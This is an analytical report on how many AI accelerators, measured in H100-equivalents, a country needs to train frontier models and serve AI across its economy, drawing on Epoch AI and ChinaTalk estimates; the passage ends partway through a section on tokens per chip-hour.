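# How Many Chips a Country Needs to Train Frontier AI and to Supply Many AI Firms

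## What counts as a country's chip stock, and how is it measured?

A country's chip stock is all the AI accelerators, or AI chips, that its firms and public bodies can use. An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices) and adding up the results. It is faster at this than an ordinary computer processor because it does thousands of multiplications at once. Most accelerators descend from graphics processors, which is why the industry still calls Nvidia's products GPUs. Google designs its own line, the TPU, and the Chinese firm Huawei sells one called Ascend. Governments now treat the size of these stocks as a matter of national strategy, and since October 2022 the United States has limited which chips its companies may sell to China.

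An accelerator's usefulness depends on both its arithmetic speed and its memory. Engineers measure arithmetic speed in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one operation on numbers with a fractional part. The chip keeps the model in fast memory beside the processor, and the memory's bandwidth is the rate at which numbers can move between the two. If the arithmetic is fast and the memory slow, the processor spends much of its time idle. Arithmetic speed has been growing faster than memory for years. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that Nvidia's arithmetic speed doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years, depending on the number format, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, 16-bit arithmetic speed grows about sevenfold in four years, while memory size and bandwidth grow a little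 more than twofold.

### Three uses for the same chips

The best-known use of AI chips is the final training run, which produces the model that a firm releases. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters) by passing large amounts of text and other data through it, and the largest runs occupy tens of thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Firms also use chips for research before and during that run, including small trial runs, runs that fail, generating training data and testing half-finished models. Outsiders tend to leave this research out when they count the chips behind a model. A third use is serving, which engineers call inference and which means running the finished model to answer requests. Models read and write in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and every token takes some chip time.

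Epoch AI, a research organisation and the main public source of estimates on AI hardware, uses the same three headings in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which aims to show how much computing capacity leading developers use for each.

A chip can serve any of these uses, but only one at a time, so the hours an accelerator spends answering questions are unavailable for research. A large training run also needs chips that sit together and exchange data at high speed, whereas many serving jobs fit inside a single server or rack. A country can therefore have plenty of chips that serve models well but are little help with the largest training runs.

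### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count is of little use. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which takes as its yardstick the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, has the definition: take the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, divide by the same figure for the H100, and multiply by the number of chips. The H100's figure is 1,979 trillion operations per second, so

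H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion).

"8-bit" refers to the precision with which the chip stores each number. Lower precision takes less memory and computation, and Epoch chose this format because it understands that leading developers now use it widely for both training and serving models. The table gives approximate ratings for chips that often come up in arguments about national stocks.

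| Chip | H100e per chip |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (made for China, 2024) | 0.15 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 0.32 |
| AMD MI308X (made for China) | 0.66 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 |
| Nvidia H800 (made for China, 2022) | 1.0 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 ("Blackwell") | 2.5 |

The ratings for the H20, A100, MI308X and H800 are the H100e totals divided by the chip counts in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The other ratings are Epoch's. By these ratings, a firm with 100,000 Ascend 910Cs has 76,000 H100e, which a rival could match on paper with about 30,000 B200s.

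### Where the unit misleads

On this scale, an H20 counts as only about 0.15 of an H100. Nvidia designed the H20 after the US tightened its export limits on arithmetic speed in October 2023. ChinaTalk estimates Chinese purchases up to April 2025 at about 1.5 million H20s, or about 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at serving models.

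When a model generates text, the H20's slow arithmetic matters much less than its memory bandwidth. To produce each token, the chip reads all or much of the model's parameters from memory, does a fairly modest amount of arithmetic, and then starts over for the next token. It also keeps intermediate results for the whole conversation in fast memory so that it need not process the earlier text again. According to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, long conversations strain that memory so much that operators have to move some of the results to slower memory. If ChinaTalk's judgement is right, the same 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100s for training and at least 1.5 million for running a chatbot, nearly seven times as many.

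Epoch has since built a second measure to deal with this. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips for serving by their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic. The choice of measure affects estimates of world capacity as well as the rating of a single Chinese-market chip. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the arithmetic capacity of all the AI chips ever sold grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to serve AI agents (programs that call a model many times to finish a task) grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1). A Russian press account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives more detail. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied half of the world's peak arithmetic by mid-2026 and about 73% of its serving capacity. One GB300, which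 is a B300 sold as part of a larger system, serves as much as eight H200s. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, so the H100e scale rates the two the same and counts a GB300 as only about two and a half H200s.

The new index calculates a chip's potential throughput without accounting for how mature its software is. When Epoch checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the calculated throughput. If the H200 comes closer to its calculated figure, the true ratio between the GB300 and the H200 is below eight. The index also assumes that each request arrives with 262,000 tokens of context already stored and adds about 1,000 new ones. The chips would probably rank differently on short chats.

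The H100e also doesn't measure the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia made the H800 for China by slowing the H100's connections to other chips without changing its arithmetic speed, so each H800 counts as one H100e. (ChinaTalk thinks the H800 was barely worse in practice, and blames badly designed export rules.) Nor does the H100e account for software, which matters most for Huawei. Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China by rated speed, but cautions that rated speed may not match real-world performance.

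The H100e is therefore a reasonable unit for training, where arithmetic speed matters most, provided that the software works and the chips are in large enough groups. It is a poor guide for serving models because it undervalues chips with ample memory or fast links and overvalues chips whose software keeps them well below their rated speed.

### Chips sold and chips running

No chipmaker publishes a complete count of the chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates unit sales from revenue. For Nvidia, it splits quarterly AI computing revenue among chip models, partly based on executives' comments on earnings calls, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. For example, analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion, which implies a price of roughly $12,000 per chip.

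The one good outside check on Epoch's model comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low. Those errors are respectable for an estimate built from revenue and press reports. There is less evidence on other makers, and Epoch is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. In most of Epoch's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower.

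The database counts chips as sold once they are delivered and ready to install, so its totals include some that still lack a building, a power connection or a network. The totals also include retired chips, but this matters less because sales have grown so fast that the last two years account for the large majority of the total.

Published world totals differ because they don't all include the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 gave 17.1 million, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI put sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million. Much of the difference probably comes from the last quarter of 2025. The figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to about 4.5 million H100e shipped in that quarter,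 and a count that stopped in the autumn would miss nearly all of them.

The number of chips running depends on how long they take to go from delivery to operation. If the lag is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If it is two quarters, the third quarter's shipments have to be subtracted as well as the fourth's. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which suggests third-quarter shipments of around 3.6 million H100e and leaves roughly 12 million running. The range from 12 to 16 million comes entirely from a guess about how quickly data centres install chips.

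If buyers had received about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, Epoch's 2.6-fold annual growth rate gives a rough total of 31 million by mid-2026. Working forward from 20 million, with quarterly shipments still growing 2.5-fold a year, gives 33 million. The two estimates share most of their inputs, so their agreement proves little, but a little over 30 million H100e sold by the end of June 2026 is a fair working figure. Perhaps 26 million of those were running, if the lag was one quarter. The figure of "about 20 million AI chips" also appears in the 2026 press. For instance, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, gives this figure without specifying whether it means physical chips or H100-equivalents. The difference could be large, because the newest chips are rated at 2.5 H100e each.

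Some companies report their capacity in gigawatts of electricity instead. The AI Index put the power draw of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025. Only 11.8 gigawatts of that went to the chips themselves, and the rest went to cooling, networking and other equipment. Dividing 17.1 million H100e by the full 29.6 gigawatts gives about 580,000 H100e per gigawatt. Newer sites have somewhat more H100e per gigawatt. Epoch AI puts an Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, at about 700,000 H100e on 1.1 gigawatts, or nearly 640,000 per gigawatt.

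### Owned, rented and linked together

Most developers of frontier models, those at or near the best available capability, do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A list of chip owners is therefore a poor guide to who is building models. OpenAI, for example, rents its capacity, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

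A country's chip stock can reasonably be counted by owner, location or user. If an American cloud company runs a data centre in Malaysia and rents its chips to a Chinese developer, those chips count as American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It counts by location, using customs records and data on domestic production. ChinaTalk's April estimate of about an eighth of the world total for China includes rented chips, though its method also differs in other ways. A count by user best shows what a country's firms can build, but it is the hardest to make because cloud companies seldom disclose their customers. Any figure for a national stock is hard to interpret unless readers know whether it includes rented chips.

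Renting also affects how much of a country's chip stock can train frontier models. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's computing capacity but a third of its frontier-usable compute, meaning chips in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. A cluster is a group of chips on a network fast enough for them to work on one job. The chips that Chinese firms rent abroad are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips are.

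Even the largest data centres hold a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre had 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and that the largest in June 2025 had 300,000. The latter was about 2.5% of the roughly 12 million H100e sold by then. That share is rising because the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, while the total stock has grown 2.6-fold a year.

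### One stock, two kinds of demand

A country therefore needs chips both to train models and to serve them to users. Training a model, including the research behind it, takes the same amount of computing however many people later use it. Serving takes computing for every request, so the chips required grow with the number of users and how much each of them asks for. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to serve them. A stock that is ample for producing one leading model may fall far short once several firms each train their own and all try to serve a whole economy. The two needs should therefore be counted separately, beginning with the chips it takes to develop a single frontier model.

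## How many chips does it take to develop a frontier model?

The number of chips in a final training run depends on how much arithmetic the run takes, how fast each chip works, and how long the developer is willing to wait:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

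### Working the formula

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If each chip does useful work at 35% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), it contributes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the run needs about 165,000 H100s.

The chip's speed is the only published specification in that calculation. The 35% is an assumption, though a reasonable one, since the FLOP and chip-hours Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, imply about 34%. The 100 days is a guess. Training for 150 days would take only 110,000 chips, and training for 60 days would take about 275,000.

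A different method gives a lower number. Epoch AI started from what xAI had disclosed about its previous model, Grok 3, assumed how far the company had scaled up, and estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or 102,500 chips running for 100 days. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million hours, the chips would have to run at about 56% of their 16-bit peak, which is high compared with Meta's 34%. xAI may have done some of the work in the faster 8-bit format, or the FLOP estimate may be too high. Epoch warns that both figures rely on public statements by xAI that are often vague. The evidence allows little more precision than a range of 100,000 to 165,000 H100s for 100 days.

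xAI had that many. Its Colossus site in Memphis held 200,000 H100s and H200s by March 2025, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At about $2 per chip-hour, Epoch's 246 million hours come to $490 million, and Epoch estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, an average draw of nearly 130 megawatts if it lasted 100 days. On newer hardware the count falls: 40,000 to 66,000 Nvidia B300s would match the H100s on peak speed.

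This formula uses 16-bit speed, whereas the H100-equivalent (H100e) compares chips by their 8-bit speed. For Nvidia's recent chips this makes no difference, since they all run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) rates chips that lack 8-bit arithmetic by their 16-bit speed, so a stock of such chips could do about twice as much 16-bit training as recent Nvidia chips with the same H100e total.

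Other frontier models were trained in much smaller runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. It said this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Grok 4 took nearly 90 times as many chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and scored close to that year's leading American models on many standard tests.

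The table converts several training runs to a common length of 100 days. Conversions from FLOP estimates assume H100s at 35% utilisation.

| Model | Chips needed for 100 days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 1,160 (H800s) | Chip-hours that DeepSeek reported |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 11,000 (3,600 to 33,000) | FLOP estimate by Epoch AI, from Anthropic's remarks on cost |
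| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 36,000 to 165,000 | Cluster size and duration as estimated by Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 50,000 (17,000 to 66,000) | FLOP estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 100,000 to 165,000 | FLOP and chip-hours as estimated by Epoch AI |

All but one of these five estimates come from the same organisation, so they are not fully independent, but the spread is far too wide to be an artefact of that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the best programming models in the world when Anthropic released it, and its final run probably took around a tenth of the chips that Grok 4's did. The largest runs are therefore a poor guide to the minimum number of chips needed for a leading model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite its record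 pre-training.

### How fast runs and clusters have grown

The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (90% interval 4 to 6). The number of chips has grown much more slowly, because most of the increase came from faster chips and longer runs. Pilz and colleagues found that, among some 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, the performance of the ten fastest grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold. The largest company-owned clusters grew faster, at about 3-fold a year when measured at their fastest number format, and the length of the largest runs grew 1.4-fold a year. Together, these imply that the computing used in the largest runs grew 4.2-fold a year, which matches what earlier work had found for 2018 to 2024.

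Developers can't keep lengthening training runs indefinitely, since a model that takes a year to train may be out of date by the time it is finished. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If run times stop growing, training compute will grow more slowly after 2027 unless developers add chips faster or split runs over more clusters.

The largest single sites are keeping up so far. According to Epoch AI, the record rose from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. By November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the largest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's Horinger site at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and its *Huawei Horinger* estimates that site at 81,000 H100e, which implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can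 do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the biggest site of December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's run, which once defined the frontier, that many times in a month, and expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 by the end of 2027.

Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and early 2025, the largest company-owned cluster was about ten times as fast as the largest training run required. This suggests that cluster size did not limit the final run and that most of a big cluster was free for other work. But the margin seems to have shrunk with Grok 4. At the 40% utilisation Pilz and colleagues assume, a 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 1.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. xAI's Colossus cluster peaked at about 2 × 10²⁰ in 16-bit arithmetic in March 2025, which is 1.4 times the speed needed, or 2.8 times if xAI trained entirely in 8-bit. Either way, the run would have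 used a large part of the world's biggest cluster for months.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI, by contrast, very likely used less computing for the final training run of GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for that of GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and in post-training it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much computing on pre-training as on post-training. Then the methods behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made extra post-training far more productive. Tripling the computing spent on post-training became at least as useful as tripling it for pre-training, and added very little to the total because post-training had used so little before.

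Epoch illustrates the saving with a hypothetical model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the newer methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch calls this a rough estimate from limited data, and the gain depends on the benchmark.

According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which might have produced something better still, because it lacked the time, the chips for experiments and perhaps the training data. Experiments on a large model take longer and use more chips, and OpenAI faced strong competition, with Anthropic's models consistently ahead at programming. Epoch expected the saving from smaller training runs to be temporary. Post-training was growing perhaps tenfold every four months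 and at that rate would soon match pre-training in scale, after which further growth would again require larger runs. OpenAI's total spending on development also rose while its final training run shrank, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Good evidence on 2026 runs is scarce. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. The Chinese delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses whether that is plausible. Other estimates rely on extrapolation. Epoch AI counts Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. By the formula, a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes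 33,000 H100s for 100 days.

If the largest training run has grown fivefold in the year since Grok 4, it reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2026. At 35% utilisation over 100 days, a run of that size takes about 830,000 H100s or 330,000 B300s, slightly more than Meta's entire Prometheus site held in May. I think this is the high end, because GPT-5, a recent flagship model, fell well below the trend, and a developer with such a site would have to stop nearly everything else on it to do the run.

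### Why the chips must be linked

Thirty data centres with 5,000 H100s each contain nearly as many chips as a Grok 4-scale run needs, but a developer could not simply divide the run among them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone fill 25 chips, before counting any working data. Developers therefore split the model across a group of chips, which exchange intermediate results many times in every training step. Thousands of these groups work in parallel, each on a different part of the training data. At the end of each step, the groups add together the corrections they have calculated, and each group applies the sum to its copy of the model. Every group must wait for the slowest one before starting the next step.

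Any delay in the network idles the whole cluster. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's arithmetic performance at a third of its price, but the two chips are equally good value only if they also move data equally well.

Failures have a similar effect, since one broken chip can halt a run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If the rate rises in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 165,000 would have one every 18 minutes. Developers cope by saving the model's state often, keeping spare machines ready and restarting from the last save. Meta still kept its cluster productive more than 90% of the time, so an experienced team can manage failures, but that skill is hard to buy along with the chips.

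Developers can train a model across several sites, but how well this works depends on the connection between them. In each step, each site adds up the corrections from its own chips and exchanges only the total with the other sites. For a trillion-parameter model, that total is again two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries one trillion bits per second takes 16 seconds to send it, which is too long if a step takes 10 or 20 seconds. Large developers have therefore laid much faster links between a few of their own sites. Google trained the first Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023. OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-4.5 that it had pre-trained the model in several data centres. (The table's cluster estimate for GPT-4.5 rests mainly on one Microsoft site in Arizona, so it may miss some of the chips.) Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had connected its new Wisconsin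 and Atlanta sites with a dedicated network so that they could work on the same job.

Alternatively, the sites can exchange results less often, with each training alone for, say, a hundred steps before they merge their versions of the model. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model this way on machines spread over three continents. But that run took several thousand times less computing than Grok 4, and merging rarely may somewhat reduce the model's quality at larger scale. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to move towards splitting runs anyway, because if past trends continue, the largest cluster of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of electricity, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. For now, splitting a run works for companies that own a few very large sites and can pay for the fibre between them, but it is much less useful to a country whose chips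 are spread across hundreds of small data centres.

### What the final run leaves out

Most of the computing used to develop a new model goes to experiments and other research, including whole models that the developer never releases, rather than to the final training run. In a podcast interview that Transformer quotes, Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, called such experiments essential for making sure the method is right before a long and costly run.

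OpenAI is the best-documented case. Epoch AI reconstructed the company's 2024 spending from press reports on documents shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's accounting charge for a larger outlay spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the outlay $2 billion and total spending on research and development (R&D), including training, $5 billion. It then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from April 2024 to March 2025, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, cost just under $500 million.

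If the charge covered four years rather than the assumed two, the outlay would have been $4 billion, the total $7 billion and the final runs' share about 7%. The investor documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which provided a check. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models the two companies had released. They converted each model's FLOP into chip-hours with the formula above and priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.

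| Developer and period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Research compute ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |

Research compute in the last column is everything except the final runs. The three firms spent between 3.4 and 9.4 times as much on research as on the runs that produced their released models. MiniMax's low ratio depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model. Denain and Wu could only estimate that training it cost between $5 million and $51 million. If they leave that training out, the final runs' share of the total drops to 12.2% and the ratio rises to about 7. This ratio is slightly too high, because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo.

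Firms behind the frontier might need less research, since they can copy what has worked for others or train on a stronger model's outputs. MiniMax fits this hypothesis, at least when Hailuo is included, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three firms are too few to settle the question. The accounts do show that OpenAI's pattern also appears at firms that spent less than a twentieth as much, so it isn't peculiar to one rich company.

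Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between jobs or while someone fixes a bug, so research probably takes a smaller share of FLOP than of spending. Spending is still the better guide for counting chips, because a chip that a research team has reserved is unavailable to anyone else even when it is idle.

These ratios can be used to estimate how many chips a developer needs. For a developer that makes one model on the scale of Grok 4 each year, the final run takes 246 million H100-hours on Epoch's estimate, or 397 million if 165,000 chips run for 100 days. Research takes another 3.4 to 9.4 times that, which brings the total to 1.1 to 4.1 billion H100-hours. Spread evenly over a year, this is equivalent to 125,000 to 470,000 H100s running continuously, of which the final run accounts for only 28,000 to 45,000. All developers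 also train smaller models, so they need more chips than this.

OpenAI's spending gives a figure in the same range. At $2 per H100-hour, $5 billion buys 2.5 billion hours, enough to run 285,000 H100s throughout 2024. That is probably too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's whole stock grew from 103,000 to 386,000 H100 equivalents during the year, or perhaps 210,000 to 245,000 on average. About a quarter of the spending went on serving, so R&D probably used about 160,000 to 180,000. OpenAI may have paid more than $2 an hour for the equivalent of an H100, particularly on older chips. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute, which at $1.50 to $3 an hour pays for 155,000 to 310,000 H100s over the full year.

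A firm competing at the frontier in 2024 or 2025 needed roughly 150,000 to 300,000 H100s for development alone, even when the training run for its best model used far fewer. The number will have risen since, as OpenAI's projected jump in spending to $9 billion in 2025 indicates.

### Research that resembles serving

Developing models and serving them have become harder to separate, mainly because of reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the recent growth in post-training. The model gets a problem, such as a piece of broken software, and writes many attempted solutions. A program scores the attempts, for example by running the repaired code, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely, then the cycle repeats. Most of the chip time goes into writing the attempts, which chips do token by token, just as they do when answering customers.

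Reinforcement learning can need many more chips than pre-training for the same amount of computation, because memory speed limits text generation and so keeps utilisation low. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, an inconsistency that shows how little anyone outside the firms knows about utilisation. At 35% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training takes 33,000 H100s for 100 days. The same amount of reinforcement learning at 10% takes about 116,000 H100s over the same period. As reinforcement learning takes up more of each run, estimates in FLOP will increasingly understate the number of chips needed.

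The chips for this work also don't all need to be in one place. Attempts at different problems don't depend on one another, so separate servers can generate them, and only the chips that update the parameters have to form a tightly linked cluster. A chip such as the H20, which has slow arithmetic but plenty of memory bandwidth, would be a bad choice for pre-training but a decent one for generating attempts. Firms also use models to write synthetic training data, which is the same kind of work. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute of a large model that wrote its training data. No convention exists, and published run sizes differ in what they include.

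AI agents that do research also need chips. An agent runs as inference when it writes code, launches an experiment and reads the results, though the firm would count this computing as R&D. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario about automated AI research, projects that a leading company in 2027 would use only 5% to 10% of its computing to run its AI researchers. Their experiments would take 35%, synthetic data 20%, and training runs and outside customers about 20% each. Those numbers are guesses, but it makes sense that the experiments would use more computing than the agents, because an agent that thinks for an hour can launch an experiment that occupies thousands of chips for a day.

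A firm short of chips can use the same ones to serve users and to develop models. DeepSeek said in March 2025 that it uses all its serving machines for user requests during the day, then moves some of them to research and training at night, when traffic falls.

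## How many chips does it take to serve AI to a whole economy?

A country that serves AI models to its whole economy needs chips in proportion to the tokens its people and programs use:

chips = tokens per day ÷ (tokens per chip-hour × 24 × share of hours in use)

Suppose users ask for 1 trillion tokens a day, a busy chip processes 10 million tokens an hour, and the average chip is busy 60% of the time. Chips then handle an average of 144 million tokens a day each, and the country needs about 6,900 of them. Governments and companies publish token totals, though they define them loosely. They rarely publish how many tokens a chip processes per hour or how much of the time it is busy, and plausible figures for tokens per chip-hour differ by a factor of several thousand.

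### A count of China's workloads

In April 2026, Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk tried to estimate how many chips China needs, a day after his colleague Aqib Zakaria published the newsletter's count of Chinese chips. Corvino listed uses such as chatbots, video generation, surveillance, systems that recommend videos and products, and business software that sends requests to a model over the internet. He then estimated how many chips each use would occupy if the chips ran around the clock. The total was 237,000 H100e.

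Serving chips aren't always in use. Traffic falls at night, operators keep some capacity spare for spikes, and processors wait for memory. Corvino estimated that chips are in use 55% of the time, the middle of a 40% to 70% range he drew from the literature and conversations with experts. Dividing 237,000 by 0.55 gives 431,000 H100e.

He handled training separately because it comes in bursts. He took the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3 and multiplied them by 1.5, since he suspects Chinese developers of understating their computing. He used the result to build a yearly budget for five large companies, ten mid-sized developers and five state or military bodies, with allowances for failed experiments, video and image models, and self-driving simulations. With about 50 million hours added for more exploratory research, the budget came to 298 million H100e-hours. If training chips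 work four months a year at 80% utilisation, each supplies 2,336 hours, so training needs 128,000 H100e. Serving and training together need about 558,000 H100e.

Corvino's budget for training is probably too low. In the accounts that Denain and Wu examined, MiniMax and Z.ai together spent $357 million on R&D compute, counting one year for each company. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, that would pay for 119 million to 238 million H100-hours. If the two companies used 238 million, Corvino's budget would leave only 60 million for ByteDance, Alibaba and everyone else in China.

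His last step changes the result more than all the others. Corvino assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are in use at any given moment, because many are in transit, waiting to be installed or held in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million H100e. He considers a share from 10% to 30% plausible.

This step also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 figure already allows for quiet nights, spare capacity and training chips that sit unused for eight months of the year. If 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, only the working chips should be divided by 20%. There are 237,000 of these for serving and about 34,000 for training (298 million chip-hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year), which gives 1.4 million H100e, half his result.

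| Share of all chips working at any moment | Stock implied by 558,000 | Stock implied by 271,000 actually working |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |
| 71.4% | 0.8 million | 0.4 million |

The 71.4% in the last row is the Chinese industry ministry's figure for the use of the country's computing facilities at the end of June 2026, according to *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), a Korean-language report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The report doesn't define the figure, which may cover ordinary computers as well as AI chips, or count a machine as in use once a customer has reserved it. The usage rate is the number that matters most, and people outside the industry know little about it, but this figure is too vague to replace Corvino's 20%.

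Corvino's 2.8 million is close to Zakaria's count of 2.7 million, but this is weak confirmation even though the two did not compare results until both had finished. Corvino took his 20% share from conversations and commonly quoted figures, not from a measurement, and shares between 10% and 30% would give estimates from 1.9 million to 5.6 million. People who quote such figures may already have a rough chip count in mind, in which case the two methods aren't independent. Corvino allows that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

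### Tokens per chip-hour

Where Corvino had token figures, he converted them to chips at roughly 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, or 222 tokens a second per H100e. We can test that rate against China's official token totals. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said the country used more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years*). In July, a spokesperson for the National Bureau of Statistics put daily use at several hundred trillion, according to Global Times, a state-run newspaper.

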